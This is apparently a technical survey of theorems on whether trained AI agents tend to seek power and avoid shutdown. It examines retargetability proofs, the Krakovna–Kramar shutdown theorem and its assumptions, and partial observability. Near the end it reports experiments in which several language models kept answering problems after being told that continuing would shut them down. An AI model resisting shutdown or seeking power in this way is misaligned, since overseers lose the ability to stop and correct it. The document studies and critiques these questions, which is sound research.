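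For example, let ε = 0.1, let the first arm's estimate start at 1 and the others at 0, and suppose that two of the five arms give a reward of 5 and the other three give 0. If the first arm is one of the two good ones, the learner almost always finds it at once, but has about an 8 per cent chance of never trying the other. If it tries both, it is equally likely to settle on either, so it ends up with the first arm with a probability of about 0.54. The first arm is a good one in four of the ten ways to place the two 5s. Those four placements therefore favour the first arm and the other six favour B, a ratio of 6 to 4, which is well short of 4 to 1.

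With a lower ε, B can lose even the bare majority. If ε = 0.001 and all five arms give a reward of 5, the same learner most likely pulls the first arm a hundred times and never tries another. Permuting five equal rewards changes nothing, so this orbit has a single member, which favours A.

Equal starting estimates repair both steps. If the learner also breaks ties at random, then relabelling the arms and the payments together leaves its behaviour unchanged, so p(φX | φu) = p(X | u). The proof in the previous section needed only this relabelling property and the fact that enlarging a set never makes it less probable. The 4-to-1 tendency therefore holds for every ε and after any number of trials, even one. The learner doesn't have to learn well, because with little experience it behaves more like an agent choosing at random, and random choice also favours the larger set.

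Enough experience can make up for unequal starting estimates, provided we exclude reward functions with two arms tied for best. Finding the best arm with probability above one half is sufficient. By the bound above, this takes 28 trials when ε = 0.1 and 277 when ε = 0.01.

### Leaving the first room

The planner for *Montezuma's Revenge* in the previous section could choose any screen that might be showing at step 1,000 and reach it. A learner has to discover those screens. For this case, Turner and Tadepalli use a simpler reward that gives the agent a fixed amount at the end of an episode for each key, sword, torch and amulet in its inventory. The reward function consists of four weights, one for each type of item, and permuting it means swapping weights between items. Their claims about this set-up have very different kinds of support.

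| Agent | Claim | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Exact maximiser of the item reward | In every orbit, at least three times as many weightings favour leaving the first room as favour staying | Proof |
| DQN | No change of weights gets it out of the room | Inference from a published score |
| Learner that can explore three more rooms | A swap of weights can get it out | Short informal argument |
| Go-Explore | Retargetable to a greater degree | Expectation |

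The proof for the maximiser uses the fact that the first room contains only a key. The sword, the torch and the amulet are elsewhere, so three swaps turn a preference for the key into a preference for something outside. The proposition is stated for all weightings, but the proof covers only positive ones, and for those a stronger result holds. According to the paper, an agent that explores three more rooms can finish with both a sword and a key. Together they are worth more than the key alone, so an exact maximiser leaves the first room under every positive weighting.

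DQN, or deep Q-network, is the algorithm Mnih and colleagues used in 2015 to train a neural network to play Atari games. Nair and colleagues reported the same year that plain DQN scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*, so it never collected even the first key. The player needs that key to leave the room, and every other item is outside. Turner and Tadepalli infer that, whatever the items were worth, DQN would receive zero reward throughout training and would therefore learn the same behaviour, like the agent at the fork that always goes left. The inference is reasonable, though a final score of zero doesn't quite prove that the agent never touched the key during training.

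Now suppose a learner can explore the next three rooms and ends with the most valuable inventory it knows how to get. If it stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword. Swapping the two weights makes the sword worth more, so the learner leaves to fetch it. The swap is necessary only if the learner can bring back a sword but not both a sword and a key. If it could bring back both, it would leave under every positive weighting, like the maximiser.

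Go-Explore is an algorithm that records how to return to places it has found and explores from there. Turner and Tadepalli expect it to be more retargetable than DQN because it finds more of the possible inventories, but they offer no theorem about it.

They also point out an obstacle unrelated to exploration. If every item is worth zero, permuting the weights changes nothing, just as with the five equal payments above. They say that trained policies tend to stay in the first room when there is no reward signal. Training is therefore not retargetable out of the room if the allowed weightings include the all-zero one, so they exclude it. The same problem arises for any learner whose default behaviour falls in the smaller set.

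Turner and Tadepalli speculate from these cases that more impressive training algorithms will generally be more retargetable. They imagine giving the agent reward 1 at the initial state of the game and 0 everywhere else, which any reasonable algorithm would learn to maximize by staying put. Moving that reward to the final state would redirect an agent that can find the end of the game, but most algorithms of 2022 couldn't find it. They argue by analogy that the agents of the time couldn't learn such long sequences of actions and so didn't resist their designers, but that more capable training could remove this protection.

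The game supports part of this. A reward that the agent never encounters can't change what it learns, so the agent needs some ability to explore before the reward function can redirect it out of the room. But exploration isn't sufficient. In the bandit with unequal starting estimates, the learner usually tried every arm and still fell short of the 4-to-1 tendency.

### Power as the agent knows it

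What a learner can do with a state depends on what it has learned so far. The original measure, POWER, ignores this because it assumes optimal play from every state. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues define a version for agents that fall short of the optimum. Let pol be a function that takes a reward function R and a discount rate γ and returns a policy, which we can think of as the best one the agent knows about. For γ below 1,

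POWER^pol(s, γ) = E[(1 − γ) × V^pol(s′, γ)],

where s′ is the state that the policy reaches next from s, V^pol is the discounted reward that the policy collects from there, and E averages over reward functions and over chance. At γ = 1 the definition takes the limit. If pol always returns an optimal policy, the result is ordinary POWER.

They apply it to their environment with 10^(10^10) actions at each state. This environment has two easily found final states on the left and three on the right, two of which are each reached by only one action. An agent that experiments at random soon finds three of the five and is very unlikely ever to find the other two.

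Turner and colleagues describe three stages of learning. At first the agent acts at random, and its power is the average reward of a single state. Later it can choose the best of the three final states it has found, and once it knows everything it can choose the best of all five. If each reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the best of n draws averages n/(n + 1), which gives the following values at γ = 1.

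| What the agent knows | Power at the start | Power after going left | Power after going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Everything except the two rare actions | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Everything | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

Going left gives the agent more power in the second stage, when it knows only one final state on the right, but going right gives it more power in the third, once it has found the other two.

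The agent in the second stage also tends to go the opposite way from a fully informed agent. The fully informed agent goes right in 72 of the 120 arrangements of five different rewards and left in 48, as in the previous section's count for two final states against three. The second-stage agent goes to the best of the three states it knows, which is on the left in 80 arrangements and on the right in 40. So a theorem about optimal agents can give the wrong direction for a learner that makes the best use of everything it has found.

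Turner proves in his dissertation that if a policy is always within ε of the best achievable (discounted) average reward per step, its POWER at any state is within ε of the optimal agent's. So if one action gives the optimal agent more POWER than another, it also does so for the ε-optimal agent, as long as ε is smaller than the difference in POWER. Here the difference between going right and going left is 3/4 − 2/3 = 1/12. The agent in the second stage falls short of optimal by 1/4 on average after going right, which is three times that difference, so the result doesn't cover it.

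A similar result holds for the probability that an action is optimal, at discount rates strictly between 0 and 1. If one action is strictly more likely to be optimal than another, then for small enough ε it is also more likely to be taken by at least one ε-optimal policy. This compares how likely each action is to be compatible with near-optimality, but doesn't determine which action a particular near-optimal agent takes. If ε is as large as the range of rewards, every policy is ε-optimal. The version for average reward is still a conjecture. Turner says that the required ε may be extremely small and that these results don't seem very useful in practice.

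### The convergence conjecture

Many training procedures approach an optimal policy if they run forever. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that such procedures therefore share the optimal policy's tendencies after a finite time. Let p_t be a decision procedure for each time t, such as an algorithm stopped after t steps. Suppose that p_t(A | θ) and p_t(B | θ) converge to p(A | θ) and p(B | θ) for each θ, and that p favours B over A by at least n to 1 in every orbit. They expect that, under "rather mild conditions", every p_t after some time T has the same n-to-1 tendency.

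They don't state the conditions, and a limited search found neither a published proof nor a refutation. The analysis below is not theirs and no referee has checked it, but each step is short enough to verify by hand.

**Ties in the limit.** The satisficer with threshold 3 from the previous section, with rewards 10, 5 and 0 at *a*, *b* and *c*, favours right in two arrangements and is indifferent in the other four, so it meets the 2-to-1 guarantee. An agent that goes left with probability 1/t at step t, and otherwise acts as this satisficer would, converges to the satisficer. But at every finite step it favours left in the four arrangements where the satisficer is indifferent, and from the third step on it favours right in only the other two. So there is no step T after which the guarantee holds.

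Ties in the limit do not matter if the tendency would still hold with every tied member counted as favouring A. Suppose that, in the limit, at least n times as many members of an orbit strictly favour B as either favour A or are tied. Each member that strictly favours A or B does so by some positive margin. Once p_t(A | θ) and p_t(B | θ) are both less than half that margin from their limits, p_t favours the same side as the limit. Because the orbit is finite, there is a time T after which this holds for every such member. From then on, at least n times as many members favour B as favour A, even if every tied member comes to favour A. In particular, if the limit has no ties, a suitable T exists for each orbit.

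**One T for all orbits.** The conjecture is stronger than this, because the same T has to work for every reward function. Value iteration, an example from Turner and Tadepalli, shows how that can fail. The algorithm keeps a value estimate for every state, and in each sweep it replaces each estimate with the state's reward plus γ times the highest estimate among the possible next states. This is strictly planning rather than learning, because the algorithm is given a model of the environment.

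Shorten the fork so that the agent can go directly from the start to *a*, *b* or *c*, where it stays. Let γ be 0.9, and let the estimate start at 1 for *a* and 0 everywhere else. Write r for the reward at a final state. After t sweeps, its estimate is

10 × r × (1 − 0.9^t),

plus a further 0.9^t if the state is *a*. The head start makes *a* look as if it paid an extra 0.1 × 0.9^t / (1 − 0.9^t) per step. This bonus shrinks with every sweep but never reaches zero.

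Suppose the three rewards are 1, 0.99 and 0, and the agent goes to the state with the highest estimate. While the bonus exceeds 0.01, which it does through sweep 22, the agent goes left whenever *a* has either of the two higher rewards, so the vote is 4 to 2 for left. At sweep 23 the bonus drops to about 0.0097, and the vote becomes 4 to 2 for right, which is the result the theorem gives for an optimal agent. When the vote switches depends on the gap between the two highest rewards.

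| Gap between the two best rewards | First sweep with a 4-to-2 vote for right |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 23 |
| 0.001 | 44 |
| 0.0001 | 66 |

At any sweep T, the bonus is still positive, so we can choose two rewards that differ by less than the bonus and get an orbit that still leans left. This holds even if we allow only reward functions with three different rewards, which rules out ties. For each of these functions, the algorithm settles on the correct choice, and in the limit every orbit has the 2-to-1 tendency. Convergence for each reward function separately therefore doesn't guarantee a single T by which every orbit has that tendency.

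The example gets worse if we allow equal rewards. When *a* and *b* share the highest reward, *a* stays ahead by 0.9^t after every sweep, so the agent always goes left. Turner and Tadepalli remark that the effect of random starting values disappears in the limit, which is true of the estimates but not always of the choice between two equally good states.

### What repairs it

A single T does exist if the procedures converge uniformly, meaning that the largest error over all reward functions goes to zero, and if p never favours either side by less than some fixed margin. The proof is the same as for one orbit, except that now no reward function can take arbitrarily long to settle. In the value iteration example, convergence is not uniform, although the margin is as large as possible because the optimal agent goes left or right with certainty.

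The bandit learner converges uniformly if there is always a single best arm, because the bound 1 − (1 − ε/4)^T does not depend on the rewards. The learner learns an arm's exact reward from one pull, so a gap of 0.0001 is as easy to detect as a gap of 10. In value iteration, the starting estimates fade gradually, so smaller gaps take longer to show.

A single T also works for value iteration if we exclude reward functions whose best two outcomes are nearly tied. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the rewards of the best two outcomes differ by at least 0.01, and the starting estimates lie between 0 and 10. The largest error starts at no more than 10, and each sweep multiplies it by at most 0.9. The true values of the best two outcomes differ by at least 0.1. After 51 sweeps the errors are too small to reverse their order, so T = 51 works for all these reward functions.

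Another option is to accept a small share of exceptions. If the three rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the highest two differ by less than the remaining bonus in about 3 per cent of cases after 23 sweeps, and in about 0.03 per cent after 66. That may be good enough for someone working with a probability distribution over reward functions, but once exceptions are allowed, the tendency no longer holds in every orbit.

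Symmetric starting values make the limit unnecessary. If every estimate starts at 0, value iteration treats *a*, *b* and *c* alike apart from their rewards. With random tie-breaking, the relabelling property then holds after every sweep, so the 2-to-1 tendency is there from the beginning. Random starting values also work if each state's value is drawn independently from the same distribution and p_t averages over the draws, because a single run is as likely to be biased towards *a* as towards *b*.

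Neural networks don't automatically have this symmetry. A network with random weights may treat places in a game differently, since some are near the start and some are easier to tell apart. The tendency to stay in the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge* when there is no reward is one such bias, and averaging over random initialisations would not necessarily remove it.

Even where T exists, it may be too large to matter. In Turner and colleagues' environment with the two rare actions, an agent that searches at random will eventually find both, and its choices will then lean right by 72 to 48. Finding one particular action takes about 10^(10^10) tries on average. Until the agent finds one of the two rare actions, its choices lean left by 80 to 40.

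## What can be proved about a trained agent in a new situation?

Knowing that a training run is retargetable tells us little about what the finished agent will do in a new situation. Worries about shutdown are mostly about new situations, because training can't cover every occasion on which someone might want to switch a machine off. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, prove that most goals consistent with an agent's training would make it avoid shutdown in an unfamiliar state. The proof is short and needs only small repairs. The main difficulty is its assumption that training is equally likely to produce any of these goals.

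### Reward and learned goals

CoinRun is a video game in which the player runs through a level to reach a coin. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end, and then put the coin somewhere else. The agent ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward was for reaching the coin, but during training the agent could always reach it by running to the end.

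Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues for a wider gap between reward and goal. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it would reliably choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward, and he disputes the belief that reinforcement learning tends to produce such agents. Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The computations running in the robot's network at those moments are about rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens those computations. If the robot later works out that the button causes the updates, its past rewards still won't have strengthened a desire to have the button pressed.

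One reply is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the rewarded object is the only red thing in the environment, selecting for reward also selects for going to red things. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce people who care mainly about it.

Turner thinks convergence theorems don't support the inference either. Value iteration converges to a policy that maximises reward, but proofs of this kind assume that information about every distant reward eventually reaches the agent. A real agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

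Turner later added that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without using a model of the environment. A forum question, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, reports that the writer Gwern disagrees and thinks that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. An agent that plans by searching for the action with the highest predicted reward is a clear exception to Turner's claim. But even if such exceptions are common, the theorems in the previous sections are hard to apply to a trained agent, because they permute the reward function that the designers chose, and that function may not be the one that ranks the agent's options in a new situation.

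### Turner's second thoughts

Turner came to think that he had been wrong to start from optimal policies. In an online exchange, a critic told him that thinking about them at all was misguided. The critic argued that the optimal policy for a human would probably involve being born with enormous knowledge, which does not help predict what people do. Turner replied that optimal agents were a simplified case worth understanding first, but he later added a note saying that the critic had been right and that he had been very wrong to disagree. Elsewhere he wrote that he regretted the thousands of hours he had spent on the power-seeking work and sometimes imagined retracting one or both papers.

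He did not withdraw the mathematics and still finds the theorems interesting, but as results about systems that represent possible outcomes internally, rank them and plan accordingly. The swapping argument works on such a ranking exactly as it works on a reward function. Applying it to a trained network requires knowing whether the network contains such a ranking and which rankings training tends to produce. Krakovna and Kramar assume an answer to both questions.

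### The shutdown theorem

"Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents" assumes that the agent learns a goal, represented as a reward function, and acts optimally for that goal in the states it visited during training. The training-compatible goal set contains all the reward functions for which the agent's actions in those states are optimal. In CoinRun, it includes functions that reward reaching the coin and functions that reward reaching the end of the level.

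Suppose the agent is now in a state N that it never visited in training. One action shuts it down by taking it to a terminal state, *off*, which it has never visited either. The other actions keep it running. If the agent shuts down, it receives the reward at *off* once and nothing afterwards, whereas in the earlier models a stopped agent kept receiving the reward of its final state forever.

A recurrent state is one that the agent can return to again and again with certainty. For a recurrent state b that the agent can reach from N, let V be the expected discounted number of visits:

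V = E[Σ γ^(t−1) × 1(the agent is in b at step t)],

where t counts steps from N, and the agent follows a policy that reaches b and keeps returning. If b is one step away and the agent can stay there, V is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ = 0.9.

Suppose that shutting down is optimal under some goal R, that no reward is negative, and that V is greater than 1. Heading for b is worth at least V × R(b), so R(off) must be at least that much, and therefore higher than R(b). Now swap the two rewards. Heading for b is now worth at least V × R(off), while shutting down is worth only R(b). Since

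V × R(off) > R(off) > R(b),

the swapped goal makes shutdown suboptimal.

Krakovna and Kramar argue that the swapped goal is still training-compatible, because the swap changes only the rewards of states the agent never saw. If n recurrent states have V greater than 1, there are n such swaps. Each moves the high reward to a different state, so their images don't overlap, and the n-fold theorem of Turner and Tadepalli applies. In every orbit within the training-compatible set, the goals that favour avoiding shutdown outnumber those that favour it by at least n to 1. Krakovna and Kramar conclude that at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, although that fraction has to include ties, as before.

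### What each assumption does

The paper lists six simplifying assumptions: the agent learns a goal, the goal is drawn uniformly at random from the training-compatible set, the environment is finite, no reward is negative, the discount rate is high, and the agent cannot return from N to any state it visited in training.

The discount rate γ is a mild restriction. If the agent can stay in b and b is one step away, V exceeds 1 for every γ above 0. If b is ten steps away, γ has to exceed about 0.82, and if b is a hundred steps away, about 0.97.

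The ban on negative rewards matters much more. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent at N can shut down or go to b or c, where it then stays. Staying in either state is then worth ten times its reward. The table counts the six ways to assign three rewards to *off*, b and c.

| Rewards | The agent collects the reward at *off* | Avoid shutdown | Shut down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | once | 6 | 0 |
| 10, 0.5, 0 | once | 4 | 2 |
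| −10, −5, −2 | once | 0 | 6 |
| −10, −5, −2 | at every step | 4 | 2 |

In the first row, a repeated reward of 5 outweighs even a reward of 10 at *off*. The second row shows that the 2-to-1 guarantee can be exact. With negative rewards, the agent loses reward at every step it keeps running, so it stops at once under all six goals. Designers sometimes penalise each step to make an agent finish quickly, and an agent that learned such a goal would have a reason to prefer shutdown. The last row returns to the earlier convention about terminal states and gives the same 4-to-2 result as before.

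The requirement that *off* is unfamiliar also matters, though it is not in the list of six because it is part of the setting's definition. If the agent had reached *off* in training, the swap would change a reward that training had constrained, and the swapped goal might no longer be compatible.

The last of the six assumptions ensures that the agent got no direct information from training about the rewards of the states ahead of it. But it only rules out travel from N back to familiar states, and the proof also needs a restriction on travel from familiar states to N. This is because a goal is training-compatible only if the agent's training behaviour is better under that goal than the actions it didn't take, and some of those actions may lead to N.

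For example, suppose the agent spent all of training at home, next to a door it never used. The door leads to N, where it can shut down or go to b and stay there, and there is no way back. Let γ = 0.9 and shuffle the rewards 9, 1, 0 and 0 over home, N, *off* and b. Staying at home is optimal in five of the twelve arrangements, which are therefore the compatible goals. At N, shutdown is better under two of these goals, going to b is better under one, and the other two are ties. According to the theorem as stated, b should be better under at least as many goals as shutdown. The count is reversed because swapping the rewards of *off* and b when *off* has the 9 makes it worth leaving home, so the resulting goal is not compatible with the agent's behaviour.

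It is enough to require that no actions can take the agent from a training state to *off* or the recurrent states. A smaller gap remains when every reward ahead is zero, because an agent that breaks ties in favour of shutdown then has no swapped counterpart. Breaking ties evenly fixes this. Both repairs are unpublished hand calculations. The first considerably narrows the theorem's use. The theorem then covers an agent placed in a new level of a game, but not one that could have reached the new situation from a familiar one.

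### Is every compatible goal equally likely?

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the uniform draw is the weak point. In his example, you come across an unattended pet albino snake, and you could steal it, harm it, use it to frighten children or walk away. Adding more bad options hardly lowers the chance that you will walk away, because what you have learned about theft and cruelty still applies in a situation that is new to you. Under a uniform draw, training leaves the reward of each unseen state as uncertain as before, so an agent that obeyed a million shutdown requests in training would be no more likely to obey the next one if obeying led to a state it had not seen.

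The same assumption would make most machine learning impossible. If a classifier were equally likely to learn any labelling consistent with its training photographs, it would label new photographs no better than chance. Real classifiers do much better, so training evidently doesn't choose evenly among everything that fits the data. (With infinitely many reward functions, it isn't even clear what an even choice means. Thorstad suggests limiting and rounding the rewards so that the set becomes finite.)

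Turner made a similar objection using a network trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 squares at the top right. In new mazes, the network tended to head for the top right and then look for the cheese. Most reward functions in the training-compatible set would not predict this behaviour, because they reward arbitrary squares of the new mazes. Krakovna agreed that the set does not predict how a network generalises, but claimed that it can still predict power-seeking, because most of its reward functions favour power-seeking even though they have little else in common.

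That reply works only if the bias introduced by training is not too strongly related to the choice about shutdown. We can say how strong it would have to be. Suppose that no goal favouring shutdown is more than k times as likely as any of its n swapped versions. The swapped versions don't overlap, so we can add up their probabilities:

P(avoid) ≥ Σ P(swapped versions) ≥ (n/k) × P(shut down).

The odds of avoiding shutdown are therefore at least n/k to 1. With a thousand recurrent states, even a hundredfold bias towards compliance leaves odds of at least 10 to 1. Once k reaches n, the theorem no longer guarantees that avoiding shutdown is more likely than not. In the small case with *off*, b and c, suppose one of the three has reward 1 and the others have 0. An even draw gives a 2/3 chance of avoiding shutdown, but the chance falls to 1/6 if training makes the reward ten times as likely to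 be at *off* as at each of b and c.

A preference for simple goals could easily produce a thousandfold bias. Suppose the probability of a goal halves with every extra bit needed to describe it. Ten extra bits then make a goal 1,024 times less likely, and it takes about ten bits to pick out one state from a thousand. Now suppose the agent has a short internal name for being switched off but must specify each of the thousand other states individually. The goal "get to *off*" can then be about as probable as all thousand goals of the form "get to state number 417" combined, which cancels the advantage of having many swaps.

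Simplicity doesn't always favour shutdown, though. "Every state is worth 1" is simpler than any of these goals, and an agent with that goal keeps running to collect more reward. "Collect as many coins as possible" is also short and usually favours continuing to run. Which goals are short depends on the concepts the network has learned, which the definition of the compatible set doesn't specify.

Learned compliance could make k large in the direction designers want. Thorstad argues that current systems learn features such as theft and danger and can apply them to new cases, so they may well learn that they should honour shutdown requests. He thinks an urgent request with good reasons is more likely to succeed than a bare announcement in the middle of a task. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) starts with an agent that does not resist shutdown and examines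 how fragile this behaviour is. It models shutdown as a set of safe states that the agent cannot leave.

But the behaviour that carries over from training may not be compliance. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans used reinforcement learning to maximise a language model's payoff in repeated games of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a cooperative opponent. The model learned to defect. It then behaved more selfishly than before on tasks it had not trained on, including one where a player decides how to divide money with someone else. This is further evidence against a uniform draw, but if selfishness spreads in this way, a reluctance to be interrupted might too. Rejecting the uniform draw therefore means that the theorem's prediction no longer applies to trained agents, but it doesn't show that the opposite is true.

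### Experiments on trained models

He et al. (2025) built a benchmark called InstrumentalEval to test whether language models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. It contains 76 written scenarios in six categories of behaviour, such as a model evading shutdown, copying itself or hiding unwanted behaviour. A second language model judges whether each answer shows the behaviour.

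Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used the benchmark to follow one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its later training. The model first learned to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then to favour the better of two answers (preference optimisation). The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers to problems in areas such as mathematics and coding. The researchers tested 16 saved versions of the model on the same 76 scenarios, with GPT-4o as the main judge and Gemini 2.0 Flash as a check.

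| Version of the model | Answers judged instrumental | Agreement between the two judges |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| After preference optimisation | 38.2% | 64.5% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 46.1% | 55.3% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 22.4% | 77.6% |
| Final release | 11.8% | 88.2% |

The rate rose before reinforcement learning began, peaked early in it and then fell below its starting level. Between fine-tuning and the final release, 13 scenarios changed from instrumental to not instrumental, and 3 changed the other way. In a larger model from the same family, with 32 billion parameters, the rate fell from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent between the same two stages, though Alparslan and colleagues did not test the versions in between.

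The fall at the end is better supported than the height of the peak, where the two judges disagreed on almost half the answers. The fall looks less dramatic in the judge's raw scores, where the average went from 0.30 to 0.22 on a scale of 0 to 1. The paper gives two p-values for the same paired t-test, 0.015 in the abstract and 0.009 in the main text, but both are significant by the usual standard. The cap of 1,024 tokens on each response may also have affected the scores. A version that reasoned for longer could have run out of room before stating a plan, and so scored lower for a reason unrelated to its goals.

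Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewarding a model for correct answers in mathematics or code gives it little direct reason to acquire resources or protect itself. They note that fewer instrumental answers do not show that the model lacks a corresponding goal, because it may just have become less likely to express one.

Thorstad discusses an experiment in which models acted instead of describing what they would do. Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and announced partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut the model down. They counted a model as resisting if it went on to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the prompt included an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent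 for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over all others lowered its rate to 2 per cent. Thorstad also cites work from Google DeepMind in which a clearer explanation of how to comply eliminated resistance in three leading models.

### Why one model is not an orbit

None of these experiments measures an orbit-level tendency. If a model resists shutdown in 90 per cent of runs, that figure estimates p(B | θ), in the notation of the retargetability theorems, for a single θ. The theorems concern how many values of θ favour B. At the fork, a maximiser whose reward of 10 is at a goes left every time, although its orbit favours right by 4 to 2, and more runs with the same rewards would not reveal the other five cases. The 16 versions of OLMo don't sample an orbit either, because they are stages of one training process.

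A direct test of Turner and Tadepalli's tendency would train separate agents on permuted versions of one reward function. The fork would need six assignments of the rewards, with enough training runs of each to see which way the trained agents usually go. A limited search found no published study that does this. The test would take little compute in a small simulated environment, but it is hard to say what the permutations would be for a language model, because a program that checks mathematical answers has no list of outcomes whose rewards one could swap.

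An easier version is possible with language models, because the permuted parameter doesn't have to be the training reward. An experimenter could keep the trained model and the scenario fixed, state a goal in the prompt, and permute which outcome that goal values most. This would show whether prompts can retarget the model and what most prompted goals lead it to do. InstrumentalEval doesn't isolate the effect of the goal, because its scenarios also differ in setting and tone.

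An experiment could test Krakovna and Kramar's theorem by keeping the reward function fixed, training many agents from different random starting points, and putting each of them in the same unfamiliar state with a shutdown action. In their model, agents vary in which compatible goal they happen to learn. Retraining on permuted rewards would not test the theorem, because their swaps only involve states that the agent never visits in training, so the agent would receive the same rewards and the training run would be the same. If the learned goal were a uniform draw from the compatible goals and there were nine suitable recurrent states, at least 90 of every 100 agents should on average avoid shutdown, leaving ties aside. If nearly all of them shut down, the assumption of a uniform draw would be wrong for that environment, and the count would give a rough idea of how large k has to be.

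## What changes when the agent cannot see the whole state?

In the theorems so far, every policy takes the true state as its input. Most real agents have only partial information about it, such as the view from one camera or the text of one conversation. Part of the theory still holds for these agents, but the guarantee for the fork does not.

### Observations, histories and beliefs

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds to an MDP a finite set of observations and, for each state, a probability for each observation. The agent receives an observation drawn from the current state's probabilities instead of the state. *Entropy Maximization for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2021) defines the fully observable counterpart of a POMDP as the MDP we get when the observation is the state.

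A policy in a POMDP can use the whole history of observations and actions, and often needs to. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) gives an example with three states, two of which look the same. To reach the third, the agent has to take two different actions. A deterministic policy based only on the current observation repeats one action forever and never gets there. A policy that picks actions at random gets there eventually, and an agent that remembers its last action can take the other one next. Turner and colleagues considered only deterministic policies that assign one action to each state, which is enough for an optimal agent in an MDP but not always in a POMDP.

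We can summarise a history by a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states the agent might be in. After an action and an observation o, the new belief β′ in a state s′ is proportional to

P(o | s′) × Σ P(s′ | s, action) × β(s),

where the sum runs over all states s. In words: work out where the action probably led, then give more weight to the places where o is a likely thing to see. The belief keeps everything in the history that matters for future reward. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses the standard consequence that every finite POMDP induces a fully observable MDP whose states are beliefs.

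### Why the original proof does not carry over

The proofs of the original theorems require a finite set of states, so they do not cover this MDP of beliefs. Even with only two hidden states, a belief can be any number between 0 and 1.

Even if only a few beliefs can occur, we can't shuffle their rewards freely, because the reward of a belief is an average of the rewards of states. Suppose states a, b and c have rewards 10, 9 and 0, and the agent ends up either certain it is in a or evenly unsure between b and c. These two beliefs are worth 10 and 4.5. Swapping the two values would make the unsure belief worth 10, but no arrangement of 10, 9 and 0 over the states makes it worth more than 9.5.

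Shuffling the rewards of the underlying states avoids this problem but creates another, because swapping states need not preserve what the agent observes. For example, an agent might face two doors on the left, leading to a and a′, and two on the right, leading to b and b′. On each side, its own coin toss has decided which door leads to which state. A lamp on the left shows the result of that side's toss, but the right has no lamp. The two sides have the same transitions, so they are mirror images in the fully observable counterpart. In the POMDP, the agent can follow the plan "take whichever door leads to a", but not its mirror image, "take whichever door leads to b". The proof for MDPs relies on relabelling the states in a policy always giving another policy, and this property fails here.

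The swap still works in one direction. Anything the agent can do on the right, it can also do on the left by ignoring the lamp, so the left contains a copy of the right. By the usual chain of inequalities, at least as many goals in every orbit favour the side with the lamp as favour the other side. If the four rewards are 10, 9, 1 and 0, left is better in 20 of the 24 arrangements. Partial observability therefore produces a tendency of its own, towards places where the agent can see. (This example and the counts in the rest of the section are unpublished hand calculations, except where they come from a named paper.)

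### What carries over when there is a deadline

With a finite horizon, the agent's options are finite again. Suppose it makes T decisions, has m actions, and receives one of k observations after each decision. A deterministic policy has to choose an action for each sequence of observations that might come up, and there are

N = 1 + k + k² + ... + k^(T−1)

of these, so there are at most m^N policies. With two actions and two observations, this gives 128 policies for three decisions and 2^1023 for ten. Each policy brings about one outcome lottery. Randomising between policies only mixes their lotteries, and a mixture is never worth more than the best lottery in it.

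Proposition A.11 needs only a finite menu of lotteries over outcomes from the environment, regardless of how the agent produces them. Turner and Tadepalli say that an outcome can be a state, a trajectory or the receipt of a physical item. Their analysis of *Montezuma's Revenge* already assigns the planner's rewards to observations, namely the game's screens. The proposition still requires that the larger set contain copies of the smaller one and that the swaps leave the menu as a whole unchanged.

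Some POMDPs meet these conditions. Suppose a fair coin flip that the agent never sees determines whether going left leads to a or a′. On the right, the agent chooses between two corridors, and the same flip determines whether the first leads to b or b′ and whether the second leads to c or c′. The agent then has three options, each an even lottery over two outcomes. Swapping a with b and a′ with b′ turns the left option into the first corridor's lottery, and swapping a with c and a′ with c′ turns it into the second's. Both swaps leave the menu unchanged, so all seven decision rules in the proposition have the 2-to-1 tendency, even though the agent never knows which outcome it will get.

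Without a deadline, there can be infinitely many history-dependent policies, and some basic questions about their value are undecidable. Turner and Tadepalli say they do not see how to apply Theorem 3.6 to POMDPs with infinitely many states.

### Two doors and a hidden coin

A small change to the original fork removes the copies. Going left still leads to a, but going right now leads to two doors, one to b and one to c. A fair coin flip has already determined which door leads where. The agent stays where it arrives, and only the reward there counts.

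If the agent sees the coin, it can choose whether to reach b or c. If it doesn't, each door leads to b or c with equal probability, so going right is worth the average of the rewards for b and c. The table counts the six arrangements of each set of rewards.

| Rewards | Coin visible | Coin hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 0 | right 4, left 2 | right 2, left 4 |
| 10, 5, 0 | right 4, left 2 | right 2, left 2, ties 2 |
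| 10, 1, 0 | right 4, left 2 | right 4, left 2 |

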